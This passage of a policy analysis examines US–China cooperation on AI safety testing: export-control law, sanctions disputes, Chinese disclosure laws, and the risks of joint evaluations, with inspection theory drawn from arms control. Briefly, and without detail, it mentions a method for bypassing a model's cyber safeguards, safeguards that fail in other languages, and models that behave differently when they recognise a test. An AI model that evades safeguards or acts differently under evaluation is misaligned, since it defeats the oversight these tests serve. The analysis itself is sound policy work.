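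China would meet an expertise requirement more easily than some of the Network's founding members. Elmgren and Guest noted in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Kenya and Australia had no safety institute when the Network first met. The argument for excluding China therefore has to be about whether China can be trusted.

Allies probably share more with one another because they worry less about what a partner will do with the information, but they also hold some back. CSIS warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models, and the Network's members have not promised to share all their test results with each other. A larger group can also give members different levels of access, for example through the core, associate and observer memberships proposed in IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

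### The Chinese case

Chinese officials say they support global rules for AI but object to rules that Washington writes. In July Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, and he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, has warned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology. The Korea Times traces this fear to Washington's use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

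The fear has some basis. Washington restricts chip sales to China, and Bessent has said that American laboratories must stay ahead. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

But the theory that safety is a pretext does not explain as well the slowdown that several American AI executives called for in September. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", but President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, as Lee recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). The executives were also proposing to slow an industry that their own companies lead.

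Chinese scholars who favour cooperation attach conditions to it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On those terms, a Chinese developer could hardly submit a model for testing unless American developers did the same. Cai also opposes a closed club of technological powers and wants the Global South included. Sun Chenghao also rejects a "G2" of China and the United States, though he thinks no framework can work without both.

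China's doubts about Western-led bodies are partly about prestige. Elmgren and Guest observed in 2024 that a country with ambitions to lead would not want to be seen following a trend Britain and the United States had set. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai were also competing to become the national institute, so an invitation to the Network might have gone unanswered for a while because China had not decided who should reply.

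### Which claims rest on evidence?

Some claims on both sides rest on past events, and others are mostly predictions about how members would behave. Each row of the table pairs a claim with an observation that would weaken it.

| Claim | Support so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers cross borders wherever the developer is based | Strong: the agent incidents of 2026 | Years of serious incidents that stay inside the developer's own country |
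| Admission would close a gap in standards | The gap is real, but the benefit is a prediction | Chinese members that publish no more safety results than non-members |
| Contact reveals a rival's progress | Mostly prediction | Repeated meetings that teach officials nothing beyond published research |
| Exclusion encourages rival institutions | The timing fits, but the cause is uncertain | China expanding WAICO just as fast after an invitation to the Network |
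| China would gain capability from safety work | The technical overlap is real, but the size of the gain is a prediction | Years of exchanges with no known misuse, though secret misuse is hard to detect |
| China would seek prestige and break its promises | Past agreements on other subjects | Chinese members publishing embarrassing results or accepting checks |
| Chinese members would dilute conclusions | Mostly prediction | A joint report that names serious flaws in both countries' models |
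| China would use the body to contest export controls | Accounts of the 2024 talks | Sessions that stay on safety while the controls tighten |
| A small allied group works faster and shares more | Some, from the Network's joint tests | A broader body running comparable tests as quickly |
| US safety proposals aim to hold China back | Strong for chip controls, weak for a general slowdown | Washington accepting the same limits and checks for American developers |

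### Narrow exchanges

Researchers in both countries have proposed more limited cooperation than membership. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She prefers specific projects such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and work on shared terms. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", which could begin with publicly available information about incidents.

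Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at the same event that the countries could discuss two technical problems without promising each other any restraint: how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards and principles were more realistic than arms control. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control would need.

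Kimmel asked veterans of official US–China dialogues and participants in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate twelve topics for value and feasibility. The veterans gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about almost everything. The topics that scored best on value and feasibility combined were nuclear risk, AI assistance with weapons such as chemical or biological ones, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. These ratings are opinions, but the more pessimistic ones came from people who had taken part in official talks.

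A narrow agenda limits what either side can lose, but a dispute over another issue can still halt the talks. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The Korea Times argues for keeping AI safety separate from economic competition, but the current dialogue is part of the trade consultations.

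Narrow exchanges between governments would also exclude developers, who have much of the expertise. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments on what the talks should cover, including which safety practices companies would like both governments to endorse. This would give developers some influence over the agenda without seeing a rival's model or showing their own.

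## What do sanctions and security laws mean for a firm's membership?

American law could prevent members of a shared body from telling a Chinese developer much, even if they all wanted it to join. The main obstacle is the Entity List, because anyone who sends controlled technology to an organisation on it needs a licence from the US Commerce Department. A listed firm can still be a member. Other members may meet with it, count its vote and read whatever it sends them, because the restriction covers only what the firm receives. It covers software and know-how as well as goods, and it applies to American technology that reaches the firm through a third country, so a British or Singaporean member that passed such technology on could also break the rules.

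### When a conversation is an export

*§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, counts releasing technology or source code to a foreigner as an export even if it happens inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release to include inspections that reveal technology, and spoken or written exchanges in the United States or abroad. An engineer can therefore export technology by answering a question in a working group.

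"Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that it means information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations cover. Telling a listed firm that its model failed a hacking test would probably not count as sharing technology. Explaining the unpublished training method that made another company's model safer might well count, since the firm could use the method to build its own model.

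Published information falls outside the export rules. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the online text of the regulation, information counts as published once the public can obtain it and pass it on freely, for example through a library or an open conference. An American laboratory can therefore put a safety paper online even though Huawei's engineers will read it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, a rule from July 2024, adds that information can still count as published if a group charges a membership fee, as long as any interested member of the public could pay it and join. A group that chooses its members, such as the Frontier Model Forum, could not rely on this exclusion for its internal papers.

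### Huawei and the standards bodies

Commerce put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and technical standards organisations had to apply these distinctions within days. Nikkei reported that the SD Association, which is responsible for memory cards, dropped Huawei from its member list and that the Wi-Fi Alliance temporarily restricted its participation. Huawei itself stepped back from JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips. The listing required none of this, and the three organisations, all based in the United States, soon had Huawei back.

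The IEEE, an engineers' association based in New York, told its journal editors in late May that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. The employees could remain members, submit their own work and vote on standards. The export rules already treat a manuscript as published when its author sends it to reviewers with the aim of publication, even though the public has not yet seen it. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society. The IEEE lifted the restriction within a week, after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules.

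The US government did not intend to push American companies out of standards work. Six days after the listing, it issued a temporary licence that let them continue developing 5G standards alongside Huawei. As that licence neared expiry in 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* allowed companies to release some low-level technology to Huawei in standards organisations. But this permission covered only Huawei and its affiliates, and companies stopped sharing information in meetings because other listed firms took part. Standards organisations also began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

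The Bureau of Industry and Security widened the exemption twice. In September 2022, its *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* extended the exemption to most other listed firms, provided that the participants intended to publish the resulting standard. The 2024 rule removed qualifying exchanges from the export regulations. It also covered firms under other kinds of export restriction, as well as work on a standard after publication. The bureau argued that giving up influence over standards would harm national security far more than sharing low-level technology. One of its examples was the International Civil Aviation Organization, in which the American and Russian aviation agencies both take part.

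Much of the evidence for these changes came from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules. One predicted that its lawyers would keep it out of any meeting that a listed firm might attend. Those making such predictions stood to gain from them, but the withdrawals of 2019 show that organisations do exclude a firm when they are unsure of the law.

### Would a closed evaluation group qualify?

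The US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI to its Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later, accusing both of contributing to China's military modernisation. Both objected to the listings. The Academy is a founding member of CnAISDA and one of the three that test models, so the licence problem could also arise in an exchange between evaluators, even if no Chinese company took part.

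The current exemption, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity*, has three conditions:

- The exchange must help to develop, adopt or apply a standard, which can be any document that provides rules or guidelines for repeated use. Checking whether a product conforms to a standard also counts.
- The technology must be low-level. It generally has to be in the residual category for items without an entry on Commerce's control list, or on that list only for anti-terrorism reasons. There are narrow additions for encryption and spacecraft.
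- The standard must already be public, or the participants must intend to publish it.

A public guide to testing AI models fits these conditions well. Engineers from Zhipu or the Academy could help draft it, even in closed meetings, because the condition about publication covers the finished standard, not the meetings. A group that exchanges secret test questions and never publishes a method would fail the third condition.

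The group could publish its method and then argue that each confidential test merely applies it. One commenter on the 2022 rule made a similar argument to the bureau about "plugfests", private sessions in which competitors test unreleased products together. In a joint reply to this and several other comments, the bureau agreed with most of them and extended the exemption to work on published standards, but it did not mention plugfests or AI evaluations. A group that relied on this argument would therefore be taking a legal risk.

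The content of a test could still disqualify it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that unreleased model weights have no entry of their own on the control list, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created one. But tighter controls apply to some information about biological agents and some tools for breaking into computers, and evaluators who study the most serious dangers are the most likely to need such material.

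| Exchange with a listed firm | Probable position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| The firm supplies its own model or test results | No export to the firm |
| Members draft a testing guide for publication with the firm | Exempt if the technology is low-level |
| Members test the firm's model confidentially against a published standard and discuss the details | Arguably exempt, but nobody has tested the argument |
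| Members give the firm secret test questions | Licence needed if the questions contain controlled technology |
| A member explains a technical flaw to the firm in private | Licence likely if the explanation contains unpublished technology |

The last row draws on a 2022 warning from the Bureau of Industry and Security that one-on-one technical exchanges with a listed company likely need a licence if they fall outside standards work. The law firm Wiley reported the warning in *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies Involved in Standard-Related Activities*. This is a problem for any body that shares warnings. One organisation told the bureau that it was missing urgent information about cyber incidents because the exemption for standards work did not cover information-sharing. Others asked for a broader definition that would include information-sharing, but the 2024 text does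 not mention it.

Much ordinary business with listed firms remains legal. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Amazon's cloud service had begun offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model in October, according to Zhipu. This is permitted because Amazon's customers are receiving technology from a Chinese firm, not supplying it. The same month, Qualcomm and Huawei announced an agreement to license each other's patents in areas including AI. The export rules exempt technology in a published patent, since anyone can read it.

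### The NeurIPS dispute

Seven years after the IEEE's reversal, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, had a similar dispute. It stated in its 2026 handbook that it could not provide services such as peer review and publishing to organisations under US sanctions. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, a Wired article, the handbook linked to a database that included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The policy would have affected researchers at Huawei and Tencent, who regularly present work at the conference.

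The database combined lists with very different legal effects. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals blocks most dealings between Americans and the people or organisations on it. The Entity List restricts exports to those it names. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has a more limited effect. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the provision behind it, Section 1260H, only requires the Pentagon to publish the names. A conference that treats all three lists as a ban on dealing with a researcher's employer goes well beyond what the law requires.

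Chinese organisations reacted within days. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned and the China Computer Federation had urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology had accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

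On 27 March the organisers apologised and said they had issued the policy in error, according to Reuters reporter Baptista. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the reversal came four days after the apparent ban emerged. The organisers said they had meant to apply only a sanctions list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

The American-based organisers caused the dispute by misapplying the sanctions, and the apology didn't end it. In mid-April The Wire China reported that Chinese professional bodies had revoked funding for scientists applying to attend, and that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee reviewing. A shared body could lose Chinese members in the same way even if it quickly corrected a legal mistake.

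### The order against DeepSeek

The US government can also restrict a developer's products without restricting what the developer receives. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order that removes DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies' computer systems and bars the agencies from buying them. The order had been in force since 24 July, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Many federal contractors must check whether they have supplied any of these products or used them in their government work, and report any they find within three business days.

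The civilian order does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It also excludes national security systems, but the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders for those. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is broader than those orders because it includes products built with DeepSeek's technology.

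One of DHS's reasons was that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the government has extensive access to companies' systems, so officials who typed sensitive information into its apps might send it there. DHS also cited research that found serious security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of these concerns about privacy and data collection could also apply to other Chinese and American models. The worry about servers in China applies mainly to DeepSeek's own service, because an agency that downloads the open weights can run them on its own computers.

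That distinction matters for CAISI, which is part of a civilian agency and studies foreign models. An order to remove DeepSeek from agency systems could, on a literal reading, cover a copy that CAISI keeps for testing. Agencies may request exceptions, for example when the order affects a critical function. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency decides on these requests. CAISI would have a strong case for an exception.

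The order is not an Entity List designation. Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that in June the United States was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A government can therefore keep a developer's software off its computers while the developer remains free to receive ordinary technical information.

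### Chinese laws on assistance and vulnerabilities

Some of the distrust of Chinese members concerns what their government could demand from them. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Another article allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. If a shared body gave a Chinese developer secret test questions, the agencies could cite these provisions to request the questions.

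Chinese officials reject this reading. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China had not asked companies to spy on other countries and would not do so. A Chinese law firm advising Huawei had earlier told American regulators that the law did not oblige the company to install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the exact wording mattered less than whether a company could refuse a government that faces few legal constraints. His argument is stronger than the usual one, which relies on Article 7 alone, because it would still apply if China repealed the article. There is no well-documented public case of an agency invoking Article 7 to obtain a foreign partner's secrets, but the duty of secrecy means such a case might never become public.

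Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply network products in China to report software flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also forbid anyone to share details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A Chinese developer could therefore face a conflict in a body that shares warnings, because it might have to tell the ministry about a flaw but withhold the details from fellow members.

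It is unclear how far these duties reach. The rules require suppliers to report flaws and only encourage others who find them to do so. Yet in 2021 the ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba's cloud business, after one of its engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software program, and Alibaba told the software's maintainers without promptly informing the ministry. The rules also do not mention AI models, and a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may not count as a "vulnerability" under them, though a cautious company might report it anyway.

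Western critics fear that Chinese intelligence agencies see the reports before suppliers can fix the flaws. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced connections between the ministry's database and organisations that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. These connections are good evidence that spies could obtain the reports this way, but they do not prove that spies used any particular report in an attack. Other governments also require some disclosures. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, makes manufacturers report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, a narrower duty than China's.

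### American powers over American developers

A Chinese member would have similar questions about an American developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

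The government was reacting to a possible way around Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could help someone build a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

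Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chip technology to China. It is doubtful that they can also cover the use of a model. Harvard Law Review argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the weights or the source code, so the developer has not obviously "released" any technology. The regulations also leave compiled programs out of the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can still copy a model's abilities through distillation.

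If using a model remotely counts as an export, an American developer may need a licence before any foreign evaluator, even one from an allied country, can query its model. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the directive, as Anthropic described it, would have covered British testers as well as Chinese ones. Commerce later eased the restriction. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes a letter that lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees.

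American companies can refuse some government requests, but the government may penalize them for it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In June, Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's decision in court. American surveillance law can also compel a company to help in secret. In 2007, Yahoo refused to hand over foreign users' communications without individual warrants, but it lost its case in a secret court and complied. The public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company involved until years later.

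The American system gives companies more ways to resist government orders than the Chinese system does. Anthropic publicly criticised the directive on the day it arrived, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and an American legal technology company sued over it within two weeks. Chinese developers have no comparable record of publicly challenging their security agencies. But lawsuits take time, and a foreign member of a shared body can lose access to a model on the afternoon a directive arrives.

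### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft's Active Protections Program is a practical test of these fears. Since 2008, it has given selected security companies details of flaws in Microsoft software before the fixes are released, so that they can prepare defences for their customers. Members have included Chinese companies. Some received "proof of concept" code, which shows how to exploit a flaw and could help an attacker as much as a defender.

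In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and described two of them as state-backed. It had seen the first attempts on 7 July, a day before it released its initial fixes. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security company that belongs to the programme, said Microsoft had told members about the flaws in three batches, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought the hackers had most likely learned of the flaws through a leak from the programme, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating that possibility.

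The timing justifies suspicion, and in 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after exploit code from the programme leaked. But the attackers could have learned about the SharePoint flaws in other ways. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated an attack at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and other hackers might have found the same weakness independently. ProPublica, an American news organisation, also reported that Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, though it found no evidence that they were involved. Microsoft has not publicly identified a member that leaked the information or shown that the 48-hour rule was connected to the attacks.

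Microsoft changed the programme anyway, confirming in August 2025 that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, including China, would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. They would instead get a more general written description, at the same time as the public fix. Microsoft based the restriction on the law each company has to obey, so it did not need to prove that any of them had leaked information. The Chinese companies could stay in the programme, but their customers lost the head start that had been the main reason to join.

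## What could a rival learn or damage through joint evaluation?

Microsoft kept its Chinese partners in the programme but told them less. A shared testing body could do the same if it knew which parts of its work would help a rival most. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) rates four kinds of joint safety research with that risk in mind. It concludes that rivals can write common procedures, or develop ways to check each other's claims, at fairly low risk. It rates joint testing of models as riskier but does not advise against it.

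These ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, all of whom listed affiliations in North America or Europe. Chinese researchers might rate some risks differently, such as the risk of letting American inspectors into a data centre. The group rated only the risks, so the ratings cannot show whether a particular exchange would be worth having.

### Four risks in four kinds of work

Safety research might improve AI in general, including its dangerous abilities, and a government may want to keep that improvement to itself. The rival might also gain more than its partner, which mainly worries whichever state is ahead.

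Joint work can expose secrets unrelated to how developers build AI. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's computer networks to estimate what an AI-assisted attack could do to them. A hostile partner can also do damage by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing computers lent by the other side.

Bucknall and colleagues considered how these risks apply to evaluation, verification, protocols and infrastructure. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including safety policies and definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the software and computing power that safety researchers use.

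| Area | Improves AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it checks claims and does not improve models | Minimal: partners can agree in advance what to reveal | Minimal to moderate: work on chips or data centres may reveal their design or security | Minimal to moderate: a partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
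| Protocols | Minimal: they record existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what they all know | Minimal: partners can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states may push their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: the same tools can speed up other research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own projects, but partners might notice | Moderate: it may build on sensitive national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
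| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate: some test methods draw better performance from a model | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those methods | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking contain expert knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a partner could misuse its access to the model |

No rating is higher than moderate, and infrastructure is rated slightly worse than evaluation. The low ratings for verification also depend on precautions. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see some of its security, and a partner that helped write the verification software could have left itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws in it.

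Evaluation is harder to share than verification because the partner is trying to discover something that the developer has not disclosed and may not know. In verification, a developer might name a dataset and let a partner confirm that it trained the model on that data. Protocols are easier to share than either because the partners are writing down what they all already know.

Evaluation also depends on elicitation, and a technique that improves a model's performance in a test usually works outside it too. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and the standing instructions of some reasoning models now include it. A good test of a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to build that ability, because it shows whether each change to the model has worked.

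Much of this risk depends on what the rivals test. They could avoid some of it by testing models for false or biased content instead of hacking ability, or by studying general problems such as how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. This is one reason Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint evaluation.

### A joint test of hacking ability

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute jointly test how well a closed American model finds software flaws. The Chinese testers are the visitors in this example, but Americans testing a closed Chinese model would be in the same position.

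The institutes begin by assembling 100 programs, half from each side, each with a flaw for the model to find. If the flaws are old and public, neither institute learns much from the other's half. But old flaws may be in the model's training data, so careful testers also want unpublished ones, and an unpublished flaw in widely used software can be used in attacks until somebody fixes it. The institutes could avoid this problem by planting flaws in programs they wrote themselves. Even then, an institute that contributes many tasks about power station control systems reveals what it worries about or what it knows how to attack. Either institute could also pass the other's tasks to developers at home to help their models pass later tests.

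The elicitation method is probably the most valuable thing either side brings. Each institute could try the other's method on its own country's models the next day, for attack or defence, and the one with the weaker method would gain more. The stronger one would learn that its rival has probably been underestimating its own country's models, which is useful intelligence. But if either institute kept its method secret, its partner would have little reason to trust a low score.

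How much the visitors learn from the model depends on their access. With black-box access, they could use its answers for distillation, although 100 tasks would not produce many. A bigger problem is that the testers need the model with its safeguards off, so during the test the visitors would have a capable hacking assistant that they could also use on real targets. White-box access would give them the weights, leaving the developer little to protect.

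The Americans could also learn from the visitors, because any logs the developer keeps would show how Chinese experts look for flaws. Any connection between the two institutes' computers would also give each a possible route into the other's systems. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a partner could misuse a joint test in these ways, but they think such misuse is unlikely to go completely undetected.

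Both institutes also see where the model fails. The developer can use a list of the flaws the model missed to improve the next version, but an attacker can use the same list to choose what to look for. If American companies rely on the model to check their code, the kinds of flaw it misses are the ones most likely to remain in their products. Other failures come from faults in the test, such as a task with no solution or a broken tool. Both sides can discuss these fairly safely, and doing so will help them write better tests.

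The final score reveals the least. If the model finds 60 of the 100 flaws, the Chinese institute can run the same tasks on Chinese models and estimate the gap, but it can't learn from the score how to close it. Developers often publish similar scores when they release a model, so a government would struggle to treat this one as secret unless the model was unreleased. The institutes could therefore share the score at little risk, but neither would have good reason to believe it until they had also shared riskier things.

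### A joint test of safety in several languages

Now suppose the same two institutes test whether the model's safeguards work as well in Chinese and Swahili as in English. The International Network has already run such a test. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants wanted to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, and to make test results more consistent.

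The tasks in this test are harmful requests and their translations. A request for help writing a scam message contains no national secret, and an institute learns little from seeing how its partner worded it. Elicitation is simple, because the testers mostly translate the request and send it. The test examines the model's safeguards, so testers can use the public version and nobody has to give a rival a version without safeguards.

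The failures are the most sensitive part. If the safeguards stop working in one language, anyone who finds out, including criminals, can easily get around them. But the developer can fix the problem, and the institutes could agree to keep the details private until it does. After that, the information loses most of its value to an attacker. The final scores would show how often the model refused harmful requests in each language, and a rival could learn almost nothing from them about how capable the model is.

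Each institute also has native speakers whom the other needs to judge whether a translated request still means the same thing and whether the answer would really help a criminal. Bucknall and colleagues think international cooperation could be especially useful for this kind of testing. The hard part is agreeing on what counts as harmful. Chinese evaluators count damage to China's national image as a safety failure, which an American institute would be unlikely to do. The two could still cooperate if they kept to harms that both recognise, such as fraud and leaks of personal data.

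The language test is much less risky than the hacking test, even though the partners are the same. The hacking test's methods and model access could both help a rival to attack, whereas those in the language test are close to what any member of the public could try. But the language test is also less urgent, and a body that ran only tests like it would learn little about the hacking abilities behind this year's worst incidents.

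### How much inspection is enough?

Arms inspectors face a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often fail to agree on arms limits because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much else. In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another wants to make sure that it does not. Call the chance that the inspecting state detects cheating *t*. Opening more sites to inspectors raises *t*, but it may also show them where the inspected state is weak. An agreement that relies on inspections needs a level that satisfies:

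*t*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*ₘₐₓ

The lower limit, *t*ₘᵢₙ, is the least inspection that will deter cheating. The upper limit, *t*ₘₐₓ, is the most inspection that the inspected state can safely allow. Above it, the inspecting state would gain more from using what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than from keeping the agreement. No acceptable level exists if *t*ₘᵢₙ is higher than *t*ₘₐₓ. For example, if it takes a 70 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating, but anything above 50 per cent would make an attack worthwhile, the two states cannot agree on any level of inspection, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

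Coe and Vaynman derive the lower limit from what a cheat can expect to lose and gain. With slightly simplified notation, cheating does not pay if:

δ[λ + *t*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is the largest reward the inspecting state can offer for keeping the agreement. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if its partner caught and punished it. The cheat spends *k* on each attempt to build the weapon, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. The discount factor δ is a number below one that makes future gains and losses count for less than present ones. The cheat loses its reward if the weapon works, because everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and inspectors detect it. Closer inspection is therefore necessary when a weapon would bring a larger advantage or a state could build it quickly.

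The upper limit on inspection depends on what each side could gain by abandoning the agreement. The inspecting state could use what it has learned to attack, and the inspected state could shut the inspectors out and start arming. If these two options together are worth more than the agreement, no division of its benefits can satisfy both sides. As inspectors learn more, an attack becomes more attractive and the agreement becomes harder to sustain.

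In the model, distrust alone does not make arms control impossible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find a level of inspection that worked, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm, which is closer to the position of two countries with advanced AI developers.

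Inspections are especially difficult when unrelated secrets are kept in the same place as the banned weapons. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces in Iraq because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there, and a visit could reveal how his guards protected him. Inspections can also expose weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain's navy feared that they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A testing institute might have a similar reason to avoid a joint exercise, because its partner would see how good its tests were.

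States have sometimes limited inspections and still learned enough to check compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided that they could not accept such inspections on their own territory either. The treaty the two countries eventually signed allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor served as an early information barrier. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

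Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War. These arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But three cases are too few to show that the trade-off explains most failures of arms control, and some earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the bigger obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that the details of inspection matter only if both sides are open to a deal.

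### What the trade-off means for AI tests

A joint test differs from an arms inspection because a developer usually has no agreed limit to break. As in an inspection, though, the partners need enough access to believe the result, and the host has to worry about what else they will see. In the hacking test, the visitors could trust a low score only after seeing the elicitation method and using the model without safeguards, which the host would most want to protect. The least access that would convince the visitors may therefore be close to or even above the most that the host would allow. The language test leaves much more room between the two, because the visitors can check most of the results on the public model.

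Software is also harder to inspect than most weapons. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to monitor from outside than cyber weapons of similar importance, because ships are large and look different from civilian vessels. A model that finds flaws for a company's security team can find the same flaws for an attacker, and an inspector could not tell which use its owner intended. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the valuable civilian ones. A ban on models that can find software flaws, for example, would deprive defenders of a useful tool.

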